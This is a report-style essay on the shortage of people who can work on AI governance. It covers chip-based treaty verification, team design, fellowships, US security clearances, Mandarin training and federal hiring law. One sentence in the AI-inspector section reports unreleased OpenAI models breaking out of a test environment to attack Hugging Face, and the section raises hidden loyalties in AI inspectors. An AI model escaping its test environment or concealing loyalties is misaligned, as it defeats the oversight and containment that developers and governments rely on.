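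People disagree about how much remains to be invented. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative technology. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, sets out six layers of verification but warns that significant research progress is still needed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use today but places the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, at the research stage.

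These findings are compatible because states could verify a crude agreement now, if they accepted large-scale inspections or shut down data centres, but a narrower agreement that lets ordinary business continue needs the new equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that some of the research needs "substantial serial time", meaning steps that must be done in sequence however many people are available. A government that hires a hundred engineers after talks begin may therefore be too late.

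### How many people work on verification

In 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* mentioned at least two other groups that planned to publish on the subject. About 40 people, including researchers, company representatives and think tank staff, came to the Berkeley workshop, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had initiated. Cankaya still called the field "tiny". In August 2026, IFP wrote that technical AI verification had "barely 50 people working on it worldwide" by some optimistic measures. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) also describes a small group of engineers.

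Fifty people would be under 4 percent of the 1,400 full-time equivalents that Abramovitch extrapolated for the whole AI safety field. IFP does not explain the basis for the figure of fifty, which leaves out lawyers, diplomats and arms control scholars. But even 150 people would be very few for a system that two rival powers have to trust.

An agreement also needs qualified people on both sides. Participants at the Berkeley workshop concluded that mainland China had essentially no community working on AI verification for treaties. There has been some progress since then. Shih and colleagues' November 2026 paper has twelve authors, including Chinese and Western scholars.

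Some of the shortage is a shortage of equipment. According to IFP, one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes tens of millions. Cankaya named both funding and talent as bottlenecks. A donor could buy a rack this year, which would help the engineers already in the field get more done. No organisation is responsible for having the technology ready in time, and IFP wants the US government and industry to create one that would share out test hardware and offer prizes.

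### Why each extra requirement shrinks the pool

Suppose there are 10,000 chip-security engineers in the world. If 5 percent know arms control or export controls, 500 remain. If 20 percent of those can write clearly for officials, 100 remain, and if 10 percent of those would change jobs, there are 10 candidates. These numbers are invented, but they show how three requirements, none of them extreme, can rule out 99.9 percent of a profession.

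The multiplication is correct only if each percentage refers to the people left after the previous step. Employers rarely know those percentages. They might know that 20 percent of all 10,000 engineers write well, but the share could be quite different among the 500 who know arms control. In every row of the table, 20 percent of the 10,000 write well and 10 percent would move, and only the overlap between traits changes.

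| How the traits overlap | Know arms control | Also write well | Would also change jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 500 | 100 (20%) | 10 (10%) |
| Tend to go together | 500 | 300 (60%) | 90 (30%) |
| Tend to exclude each other | 500 | 25 (5%) | 1 (4%) |

An employer who knows only the overall shares can't rule out any number from zero to 500. Knowledge of export controls and good writing probably go together, since many engineers will have learned both while advising officials. Willingness to move is harder to guess. Someone who studied arms control out of interest may be eager to leave the chip industry, but employers will also pay the most to keep an engineer with all these skills.

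In the short run, better pay affects only the last step, the share of people who would move. If a generous salary doubled that share, the first row would end with 20 people instead of 10. An employer who could redesign the job to drop the arms control requirement would instead have 200 candidates, ten times as many as the higher salary would produce.

### When a team can divide the skills

The obvious way to redesign the job is to divide it among several people. In the invented example, 1,000 of the engineers would change jobs, and a team can recruit its arms control expert and its writer from other professions. Amodo points out that scientists, engineers, diplomats and funders worked together on nuclear verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* has 27 authors, and probably none of them could have written all of it.

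A team can divide the work successfully when someone can write down what each member has to deliver. For example, an engineer who has never read a treaty can build a device that copies all the traffic on a cable, sends nothing out and shows whether anyone has opened it. The startup Lucid Computing already divides the work this way. It fits verification equipment to Nvidia servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team of attackers tries to defeat the equipment. The attackers control the test plan and publish the results, including the failures. They need to know what counts as a successful attack, but not why it matters to diplomats.

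Dividing the work is much harder when nobody has defined the question. Amodo is building tools but wants companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most. Governments can't easily answer, because they don't know which claims anyone could check, or at what cost. An engineer and an official could spend months waiting for each other's answers. Someone who understands both the engineering and the policy can discard the options that are technically hopeless or politically unacceptable, and give the rest of the team something definite to build.

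Specialists from different fields can misunderstand each other even over the word "verification." In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, a talk by the political scientist Robert Trager, computer scientists use it to mean examining a system they control. In arms control, it means examining a system that belongs to a rival who may be hiding something. A team could easily agree on a plan without noticing that its members understand the word differently.

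Reuel and colleagues describe how an agency with plenty of specialists can still misjudge a technical risk. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand the risks of a piece of flight-control software on the Boeing 737. The regulator wrongly classed the software as low-risk, so it escaped closer scrutiny before the crashes in which it played a part. Limited resources and pressure from industry also contributed, but specialists elsewhere in an agency can't help if nobody realises there is a question to ask them. The same could happen in a negotiation, where a delegation's engineers can't help unless the lead negotiator recognises that an innocent-looking change of wording is a technical matter.

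The objection is therefore mostly right, and a rare combination limits the number of teams more than the number of hires. A team of ten may need only one or two people who cover several subjects, so the ten candidates in the example could be enough for as many as ten teams. A team with only one such person depends heavily on them, though, and may stall if they leave. Employers who demand the full combination from every hire make the shortage worse. By the doubling test, more money could probably fill the well-defined engineering posts within a year. The posts that connect the subjects would take several years to fill, unless someone already on staff could learn the second subject.

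### How much of the expertise AI systems can supply

AI systems now do much of what used to require a second specialist. GovAI researchers contributed to a randomised trial of legal work, published in 2025, in which AI tools raised productivity by 34 to 140 percent on most tasks tested. Current models are much stronger than the ones in that trial. An engineer who writes badly can use them to get a clear memo for officials in minutes, along with a summary of how earlier treaties defined the right to inspect.

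IFP reports an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days proposing and testing ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97 percent improvement, compared with 23 percent for the humans. Two people are a small comparison group. The problem also came with a score that showed whether an idea had worked, and there is no such score for choosing what a treaty should verify.

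In the pool example, suppose AI help raised the share of engineers who can write for officials from 20 to 60 percent. The pool would grow from 10 people to 30. If AI tutoring also tripled the share who know enough about arms control, the pool would grow to 90. Any plausible pay rise would add fewer people, and the AI help costs very little. But it would not directly affect how many of these people would change jobs.

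AI helps less if the user can't tell good output from bad. Hiring managers reported in late 2025 that senior engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who tended to accept poorly designed code. Similarly, an engineer who knows nothing about arms control might accept a draft treaty clause with a loophole that an arms control expert would notice at once. So AI probably shortens the time needed to learn a second subject more than it removes the need to learn it, though people will likely need to know less as models improve.

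Some of this work needs people, however capable the models are. A state can commit itself only through people with the authority to do so. An official is more likely to take a late call from a former colleague than to act on an unsolicited memo, however good. And if inspectors miss a secret data centre, a legislature can question the head of the inspectorate and the government can dismiss that person. Nobody can hold a model accountable in this way, so a person has to sign off on its conclusions and know enough to defend them.

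AI may also take over part of the inspection. IFP describes "AI inspectors", trusted systems that would read a rival's sensitive data, report only whether the rival had broken the agreement, and then have their memory wiped. Human inspectors can't forget on command, so states might be willing to give AI inspectors much deeper access. But both states would have to trust the model, and the company that trained it might be one of those the agreement restricts. The unreleased OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first broken out of the company's test environment. Before relying on an AI inspector, a government would want experts to test it for hidden loyalties and weaknesses, which would at first add to the work of the same few specialists.

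### What paid training has achieved

GovAI reports that it received about 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowship in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. There were 81 places, by its higher count. About 60 percent of alumni have a longer-term AI governance job a year after they finish. Most of the others are studying, in temporary posts, or working in other fields, including other areas of AI safety.

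That is a good result for three months, but it doesn't show how much the fellowship contributed. GovAI picks fewer than one applicant in 200, and people that strong might have found governance jobs anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help, and GovAI's 18,000 applications include more than enough of them. The 60 percent figure also doesn't show how many alumni acquired a rare combination of skills, rather than a first job in a field they already wanted to join.

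GovAI also pays for longer training. In 2025, it supported 15 scholars on one-year posts, and it lends some of its staff to public bodies, including the British technology ministry and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Scholars who left that year went to the UK AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank) and Microsoft. Lending staff out gives them the time inside a government that hiring managers say is missing. A cheaper, part-time twelve-week course had 16 graduates. Ninety percent of those who answered a survey would strongly recommend it, but that figure measures satisfaction rather than career outcomes.

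Most of these programmes take early-career people and teach them about AI governance. For the rarest combinations, it should be quicker to start with someone who already has the skill that takes ten years to build. GovAI planned an Applied Track for summer 2026, open to people with experience in fields such as communications, advocacy and operations. Its one-year results can't be available before mid-2027. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes drawing AI researchers into arms control and into building verification tools. But it appeals to individuals, and those who respond will still need an employer.

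A programme for hardware engineers could be small. GovAI expected to host around 100 fellows in 2026, about twice the number of people who work on technical verification worldwide. If a similar programme took ten experienced chip-security engineers a year, lent each to a foreign ministry or an inspection agency, and kept six in the field, it would add more than a tenth of the present technical verification workforce every year. It would cost much less than a single $3 million rack of test hardware, or at most about the same if it matched chip companies' salaries.

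## Whom do security clearance, citizenship and language requirements shut out?

An engineer who leaves a chip company for a foreign ministry or an inspection agency may need a security clearance to read the most useful documents there. A clearance is a government's permission for a named person to see classified information. The two main US levels are Secret and Top Secret. Much intelligence work also requires access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which agencies keep in separate control systems. A Top Secret clearance with SCI access is known as TS/SCI.

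*Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), from the legal research institute LawAI, examines how quickly the US government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis. A Secret clearance takes several months on average, and a TS/SCI clearance takes from six months to over a year. A first Top Secret clearance costs the agency upwards of $5,000, which is very little next to an AI expert's salary, so the fee can hardly explain the vacancies. The eligibility rules and the wait account for most of the lost candidates.

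### From sponsorship to access

Nobody can apply for a US security clearance on their own. A federal agency, or a contractor doing classified work for one, must nominate them for a job that requires access to classified information. This excludes independent researchers and most staff of AI safety nonprofits, even those with clean records. A think tank can employ cleared staff only after a government body has sponsored the organisation too, normally because of a contract that involves classified information, and private donors cannot provide that sponsorship.

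Non-citizens are excluded here as well, since only US citizens are eligible. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a CSET estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who cannot get a clearance is smaller, because the 70 percent includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad. No public figure seems to exist for citizenship alone.

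The sponsored applicant fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use. Mistakes on the form cause some delay. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which covers the government's reform of vetting, investigators sent back 2.9 percent of cases between April and June 2026, and each took an average of 12.5 days to correct. The people who read the questions and decide not to apply are probably a bigger loss, but no agency counts them. LawAI suspects that the drug questions deter some candidates, particularly those from Silicon Valley.

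Investigators then check the answers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95 percent of all federal background investigations. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators may interview the applicant's family, friends, neighbours and past employers. This is easy when the applicant has lived in one American city, but harder when the applicant has former flatmates in Shanghai, because an investigator cannot simply visit those flatmates.

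Officials decide whether to grant a clearance under government-wide guidelines that cover matters such as foreign influence, finances and drug use. They are supposed to weigh the whole record, so a foreign relative or an old debt does not mean automatic refusal, but this discretion leaves room for inconsistency. Experts told LawAI that some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others disregard use from several years ago. Most states now allow marijuana in at least some circumstances, so an applicant may have to explain use that was legal under state law. Agencies can waive the problem for someone they badly need, but they seem to do so case by case, and the waiver probably adds to the wait.

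A favourable clearance decision only makes a person eligible for access to classified information. To read a particular document, they must also need it for their work, and sensitive compartmented information (SCI) requires a further review. The government also runs continuous automated checks of cleared people's records for new problems, such as an arrest, and an unresolved alert can halt a move to a new programme. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that employers have no reliable timetable for settling these alerts.

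A cleared official who changes agencies is supposed to keep the clearance, but LawAI found that the new agency can take weeks or months to accept it, sometimes because the two agencies interpret the drug rules differently. This can happen even when the old clearance was at a higher level than the new job requires. Within the Department of War, transfers take up to two days. Nobody can say which is more typical, because the government had no reliable data on transfers between agencies when GAO, Congress's auditor, looked in 2024 (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025).

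### How long the wait is now

Official figures for clearance times in 2026 range from 11 to 243 days, depending on the measure. The government groups its statistics by the risk level of the post, with Secret clearances under moderate risk and Top Secret under high risk. The contractor figures come from ClearanceJobs and the others from the Performance Accountability Council.

| What the figure measures | Secret or moderate risk | Top Secret or high risk |
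|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision that lets someone start work, April–June | 11 days | 24 days |
| Investigation only, all cases, April–June | 57 days | 82 days |
| Whole process, fastest 90 percent of cases, January–March | 85 days | 148 days |
| Whole process, contractors' staff, all cases | 197 days | 243 days |

The government-wide averages include many military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out, and many of these recruits are young and have little history to check. The averages also leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which will include many applicants with complicated lives abroad. The 243-day average is the better guide for a mid-career AI expert joining a contractor, though an expert with foreign relatives should expect a longer wait.

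GAO found that times for initial Top Secret clearances lengthened steadily between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. Investigations have since become much faster, with the average for the fastest 90 percent of high-risk cases falling from 157 days in summer 2025 to 67 days in spring 2026. This improvement may not last. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows DCSA's backlog growing from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to over 152,000 by midyear, partly because of alerts about people who already hold clearances.

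These statistics may not be reliable. The council's main report puts the same backlog at 121,000, and its two documents also give different figures for how long high-risk investigations took in the spring (67 days or 60). GAO checked timeliness data from seven agencies for 2024 and found that 86 percent of the figures were inaccurate, a third of them by at least 20 percent. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that made the process look faster than it was. Agencies say they have corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards.

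Clearance delays can keep jobs empty even after an employer has hired people to fill them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American power grids, hospitals and other essential services from hackers, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. In June 2026, its parent department promised to refill about 600 jobs. By September, about 250 people had passed screening and been hired but were waiting for their clearances, the acting director told reporters (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). Over 40 percent of the promised recruits had therefore been found but could not start work.

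If each of the 250 waits between 85 and 148 days, the agency loses roughly 60 to 100 years of full-time work. In November, Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026) still put CISA at roughly 2,200 staff, although its department had said the agency needed 2,800. The 2,200 figure comes from a congressman who was criticising the department, and the department's secretary could not give a figure of his own.

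### What an uncleared outsider cannot do

An outsider without a clearance can brief an official but cannot hear the full reply. For example, a researcher might propose using satellite images to look for secret Chinese data centres. The official may know that an agency already does this, that it tried and failed, or that the researcher has badly misjudged how many chips China has, but cannot say so. The researcher may then spend a year repeating work that somebody has already done.

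Mistakes also go uncorrected inside the government. Officials writing a secret assessment might assume, for example, that a stolen model is useless without the developer's own computers. An AI engineer would quickly spot the error, but nobody is allowed to show the assessment to an engineer who lacks a clearance. Former officials can sometimes steer outsiders away from a wasted project without revealing classified information, though their knowledge goes out of date.

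Secrecy also makes it harder to tell which problems are unstaffed. A count based on team pages and LinkedIn profiles, like McAleese's, will miss a cleared team whose members do not advertise their work. A funder could easily mistake a well-staffed secret problem for an unstaffed one. It is probably worse when everyone outside assumes that an intelligence agency must be handling a problem that no agency is working on.

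Most problems have parts that anyone can work on. The division below is approximate.

| Problem | What open sources allow | What usually needs a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Finding undeclared AI data centres | Commercial satellite images, chip sales, power use | Intelligence on particular sites and on what agencies can detect |
| Testing models for hacking skill | Tests of public models on simulated networks | The government's own standards, and tests against real defence systems |
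| Protecting models from foreign spies | Security design and known methods of attack | Who is trying to steal them, and how |
| Verifying an agreement on AI chips | Prototypes, attempts to defeat them, draft treaty text | How a rival is likely to cheat, and what inspectors may see at military sites |
| Company disclosure and incident reporting | Nearly everything | Incidents on secret systems |

Making a scorecard of AI companies requires no secret information, and most legal drafting requires very little. Some experts also have good reason not to get a security clearance. Anyone who has had access to secrets must submit later writing on related subjects for government review before publishing it, which is a serious burden for an academic or a campaigner.

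### The move to classified model testing

The US government's AI testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in 2025. It used to publish assessments of leading models. In May 2026, its parent agency NIST (2026) announced agreements with AI companies that support testing in classified environments. Companies often give the testers versions of a model with weakened safeguards or none, so that they can assess everything the model can do.

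On 2 June, President Trump signed an order on AI security (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The order requires three departments to develop a secret process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.

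About a week later, the administration had reportedly told the testing centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). That account relied on unnamed sources, but later events fit it. In August, the White House went ahead with the testing framework but kept the standards secret, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The administration also refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

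By November, the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The PBS News version, *AP sources* (2026), adds that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

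There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a type of control system would help anyone who wanted to do the same. But if all the testing standards are secret as well as the results, outsiders can't judge whether the tests are hard enough. Secrecy also limits who can do the work. A Canadian who is among the best in the world at testing models could have contributed to a public benchmark, but will struggle to join a process run by the National Security Agency.

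Nationality can also restrict access to AI models inside private companies. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also barred its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. Just Security notes that nothing prevents a similar order for a future model.

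Export law already affects some evaluators. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country. Testing whether a model can help design a weapon could produce controlled information. For one class of military information, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so Just Security expects companies to keep them away from some weapons-related tests. Safety teams would then lose people from China, which trains more foreign AI researchers than any other country.

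### How long a hard language takes

Work on agreements between the United States and China requires people who can read Chinese policy documents and hold a technical conversation in Chinese. The US Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, allows about 2,200 class hours, or 88 weeks of full-time study, to reach a professional working level in Mandarin. Arabic, Japanese and Korean take as long, Russian takes about half the time, and Spanish takes about 30 weeks. Someone who studied Mandarin for ten hours a week alongside a job would need more than four years to complete the hours, and would still have to learn the vocabulary of chip design.

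Fewer Americans are starting to learn Chinese. Enrolment in Chinese courses at US colleges fell by about 14 percent between 2016 and 2021, according to the Modern Language Association's census. The number of American students in China fell much further, from more than 11,000 in 2018–19 to fewer than 500 in 2022–23, according to the Institute of International Education. A year later, it had recovered only to about 1,700. Most people now in their late twenties with fluent Chinese and some work experience went to China before the pandemic.

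The US government spends modestly on advanced language study. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2022 that the government spent $25.6 million on three fellowship programmes that send Americans abroad to learn languages important to national security. In 2025, the Education Department cancelled that year's round of Fulbright-Hays grants, which pay for language-based research abroad. The $25.6 million is less than 3 percent of what Good Ventures expected to spend on AI in 2026, so a large AI donor could replace all of it. The first students would be ready in two to four years.

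AI models now translate Chinese regulations well enough for most purposes, so a policy analyst no longer has to wait for a linguist to find out roughly what one says. But negotiators still have to notice when the other side has chosen an evasive word, and delegations build most of their trust in conversation over dinner. Analysts also cannot put secret documents into an ordinary commercial chatbot. Language is therefore becoming less of a barrier to research that uses public sources than to jobs that involve meeting people or reading intelligence.

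### When experience abroad counts against an applicant

The best way to learn Chinese is to live in China for a year or more and make friends there. Applicants then have to list those friends as foreign contacts on the clearance questionnaire, so those who made more friends have longer lists. An investigator has to establish who each contact is and whether a foreign government could put pressure on the applicant through them.

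One participant in CNAS's 2022 focus groups had won two language fellowships funded by the US government, but hiring them then took more than two years because of their time abroad. A federal employee with foreign relatives and a childhood overseas told CNAS that the clearance process had nearly driven them into the private sector. Others had gone into debt for a graduate degree and could not afford to wait, so they took private jobs instead of the government work they wanted.

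CNAS also surveyed about 120 people interested in national security careers. Half said they would choose a government job over a similar private job that paid twice as much. In later discussions, many of those who preferred the private job cited the long wait between a government offer and the start date, as well as the pay. This suggests that shortening the wait could recruit some people whom a pay rise would not. But the respondents were already interested in government, and processing times have changed since 2022.

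The conflict between foreign experience and security clearance is real, but none of this shows how often foreign contacts delay or block an application. Official statistics break cases down by clearance level, not by time spent abroad, and there seem to be no public figures on refusals among people with language fellowships. The government could easily produce them. Boren fellows, who study languages abroad at public expense, must afterwards work for the federal government for at least a year, so officials already know who they are. Comparing their clearance times with those of other applicants for similar jobs would show how much longer they wait.

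Requirements that are each mild can together leave few or no candidates. In the earlier invented example, 10 chip-security engineers had all the right skills and were willing to move. Suppose 6 of them are US citizens and 2 speak good Chinese. If the two traits were unrelated, about one engineer would have both. But the two who speak Chinese probably grew up in China, so quite possibly neither is a US citizen.

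### How Britain differs

Britain also requires an employer to sponsor the applicant, but its rules depend more on residence than on citizenship. Applicants normally need five years' residence in the country for a Security Check, which allows regular access to secret material, and ten for Developed Vetting, which covers top secret material. Some posts are open only to British nationals, but a German researcher who has lived in London for six years may qualify for a Security Check. In Washington, the same researcher could not get any ordinary clearance. A British citizen who has just spent four years in Beijing may find it harder to get a British clearance than the German in London.

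The UK AI Security Institute has used this freedom. Its job advertisements have encouraged people to apply even if they do not meet the civil service's usual nationality rules, and many of its posts have required only a basic check. This lets it recruit from most of the world for work that does not involve secrets, which includes a lot of model testing. The targets for British vetting have been 25 days for a Security Check and 95 for Developed Vetting, but the National Audit Office reported in 2023 that the vetting agency was missing them.

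### What could shorten or avoid the wait

Interim clearances let people start work after an initial review, while the full investigation continues. Experts told LawAI that these clearances can save several months. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people being vetted start work before the final decision, but that figure includes many jobs that involve no secrets, and only about half of agencies supplied data. Starting work also doesn't guarantee access to secret files. Some agencies restrict interim clearances so heavily that new recruits can do little, and CISA's 250 recruits were evidently still waiting. Agency heads could loosen these restrictions themselves, though they would take the blame if a recruit turned out to be a spy.

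Agencies could also clear experts in advance and let them stay in their ordinary jobs until called, as in the reserve corps that LawAI proposes. Clearing 300 people would cost about $1.5 million, at a little over $5,000 each. An agency would have to sponsor every one of them and might never use most, but this would still be a cheap way to avoid starting an eight-month process in the middle of a crisis. The government would have to keep the clearances active, because a contractor's employee who has had no access for more than 24 months needs a new clearance.

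Hiring more investigators would shorten only part of the wait for a clearance. For contractors' staff, a Top Secret clearance takes 20 days to initiate, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. Halving the investigation would cut the total from 243 days to about 195, while halving the decision stage would cut it to 180. Congress or the agencies would have to pay for more people to make decisions as well. Software already decides some simple cases, and 39 of the 68 agencies that are supposed to use it had adopted it by mid-2026. The Director of National Intelligence could also issue a single government-wide rule on how many years of past drug use count, which would cost almost nothing.

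Donors cannot speed up the decision, but they could support applicants while they wait. Someone who would otherwise earn $100,000 a year needs roughly $40,000 to $67,000 to cover a wait of 148 to 243 days. A charity could pay this as a fellowship for unclassified research. The payments would have to stop when the government job began, since US law forbids outsiders to top up a federal salary, and the fellow should get advice on ethics rules beforehand. Private funders could start on this sooner than on any other remedy here. It would mainly help recent graduates with debts, and would do little for a senior engineer who can keep an existing job while waiting.

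The government can grant non-citizens a limited access authorisation, which covers particular information up to the Secret level. The person must have a rare skill, no suitable citizen can be readily available, and the information must be something the United States could share with the person's home country. A British expert on chip security might get one, but a Chinese expert on Chinese data centres almost certainly would not. Only the president or Congress could open ordinary clearances to foreigners, and neither seems likely to. Companies have more flexibility. Just Security recommends that they match the depth of their checks to what each employee can access, and save the strictest checks for those who could copy a model or switch off its safeguards.

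Agencies can often redesign the work more easily than they can clear people to do it. An agency can ask foreign or uncleared experts to build a test on made-up data, then have a small cleared team run it on the real system. CAISSI could publish the general method behind its secret standards without naming the particular targets, so that hundreds of outside researchers could look for weaknesses in the method. This would require no new hires or clearance investigations, but officials would have to decide that the criticism was worth the risk of revealing sensitive information.

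## Why do governments struggle to hire AI experts?

US agencies can struggle to hire even experts who need no security clearance, because Congress decides how much civil servants can earn and who may pay them. Most civil servants are on a pay scale called the General Schedule, which topped out at about $163,000 in 2025, before a supplement for expensive areas. In Washington, the supplement would have raised that to about $218,000, but the law capped the total at $195,200. An agency could ask permission to pay more for a few critical posts, normally up to $250,600.

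AI companies pay far more than governments do. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards, which came on top of salaries, averaged about $1.5 million per employee, nearly eight times the federal pay cap. A few very large awards probably raise the average, but a government recruiter trying to hire a good model tester is still likely to offer a fraction of what that person earns now.

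A donor usually can't top up a government salary, because criminal law forbids outsiders to pay most federal employees for their government work. Experts can't normally work for free either, because the Antideficiency Act bars agencies from accepting volunteers unless another law allows it. An agency also needs specific legal power to accept a charitable gift towards someone's salary, and LawAI thinks most agencies lack it. Donors and agencies therefore have to use one of the exceptions that Congress has written into the law.

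### The faster ways in

Several routes let an agency skip the usual public competition for a post. Each suits some experts and excludes others.

| Route | Who can use it | Who pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | The agency, the lender or both | No for-profit companies |
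| Expert or consultant appointment | People from any employer, or none | The agency, up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or nobody | No work that regular staff do |
| Schedule A appointment | Usually people from any employer | The agency, at normal federal rates | Often short, from 60 days a year |
| Contract | Staff of an organisation with a government contract | The agency, through the contract | No decisions on the government's behalf |

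The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) is donors' most direct way to place someone in a federal office. A university or nonprofit lends an employee for up to two years, extendable to four, and negotiates with the agency over who pays the salary. The lender can pay the full salary, and a foundation can cover the lender's costs. The employee may lead a project but can't supervise federal employees, and the lender can recall them at any time.

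But the IPA route excludes the employers with the most relevant staff. Anthropic is ineligible because it is a public benefit corporation, which counts as a for-profit company, and it is unclear whether OpenAI qualifies. An Anthropic engineer could move to a nonprofit and go into government from there, but only after at least 90 days at the nonprofit. Independent researchers can't use the route because they have no employer to lend them.

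Consultants can come straight from a company, and may keep their salary there if they give up their government pay. However, they can't do work that the agency's regular employees do or fill in when the agency is short of staff. CAISI therefore couldn't use consultants just to get more people to run its model tests. It could ask one to advise on a kind of test that nobody there knows how to run, but its lawyers would have to define the job carefully. LawAI found that agencies tend to use these appointments sparingly. The Federal Trade Commission had nine unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal year 2021.

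Schedule A is a set of exemptions from competitive hiring. One covers any critical hiring need, but only for 30 days, extendable once by another 30. Another lets university faculty serve for up to 130 working days a year, and industry exchange programmes can last up to four years. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, can add a new exemption without going to Congress. But the hiring agency has to pay the whole salary, at the usual rates.

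An agency can also designate someone it has hired as a special government employee if it expects them to work no more than 130 days in any 365. Special government employees may keep drawing a company salary even for days when the government also pays them, which removes most of the financial sacrifice. The arrangement works well for a crisis or a single round of tests, but someone who works half the working year can't easily run a programme.

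Contractors aren't bound by the federal pay scale or most of the personal conflict-of-interest rules. But the agency still has to make the final decisions itself, and it needs employees who can judge the contractor's advice. An agency with no chip-security expert on staff may not know whether to believe a chip-security firm's report. Choosing a supplier for a new contract can also take up to two years, though an agency can order work under a suitable existing contract in a few weeks to a couple of months.

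Even expedited appointments routinely take three to six months, according to LawAI, and an IPA assignment, in which another organization lends an employee to the agency, can take a year. Lawyers for both organizations have to agree on terms, which is slowest the first time they work together. For a consultant, the agency has to check that the duties are legal. New arrivals then wait a few weeks for a building pass, a computer and access to files. Any security clearance can add months. Hiring managers may also misjudge applicants, since some capable safety researchers have only a bachelor's degree and federal recruiters often expect more. LawAI thinks a Schedule A appointment for a critical need might take only days or a couple of weeks in an emergency, but this is a guess, since nobody has tried to hire AI experts that quickly through this system.

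### A researcher with unvested shares

Conflict-of-interest law causes the most trouble for people who work at AI companies. Suppose CAISI asks a researcher at an AI company to spend a year helping to test that company's next model. The company has promised the researcher $2 million in shares, which will vest (become theirs) over the next three years if they stay.

Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids government employees to take a substantial personal part in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their finances. It also covers the finances of a spouse, an outside employer, or a company with which they are negotiating for a job. Testing a named model could easily fall under this law, because a bad result might delay the model's release and reduce the value of the company that developed it. A researcher's shares in that company can create a conflict as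 soon as they are granted, even if the researcher can't sell them yet. Breaking the law carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offence is wilful.

The researcher could resign from the company, but would normally lose the $2 million in unvested shares. A separate ethics rule would generally bar them from working on matters involving their former employer for a year, unless the agency made an exception. Since the job lasts a year, they could give up the shares and still be unable to do it.

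The company might instead let the shares vest early so that the researcher could sell them, but this could count as illegal outside pay if the researcher is already a regular government employee. A payment before they join the government is safer. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed unconditional payments that Boeing had made to executives before they became federal employees. But a large special payment from a former employer generally bars the recipient for two years from working on matters involving that employer, so it would not help with this job.

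As a special government employee, the researcher could keep a company salary and would have less trouble with early vesting. But Section 208 would still apply in full. An official could waive it after deciding that the financial interest was too small to affect the researcher's work, but few officials would want to sign such a statement about a $2 million stake in the company being tested.

CAISI could give the researcher other work, such as protecting test data from theft. Testing a competitor's model might not remove the conflict of interest, because a bad result for a close rival could raise the value of the researcher's own shares. The agency could also exclude them from certain meetings and files. Even after leaving, former federal employees can never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter they worked on there, such as a research programme. LawAI reports that MIT's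 lawyers go further and tell returning staff to stay out of the same matter entirely.

The law seems right for this job. The public would have little reason to trust a favourable result from a tester with $2 million at stake, and the company can let the researcher answer CAISI's questions without joining the government. The law does more harm when an agency wants the researcher for a broader post, such as designing tests for every developer, because it then has to keep them out of much of the work.

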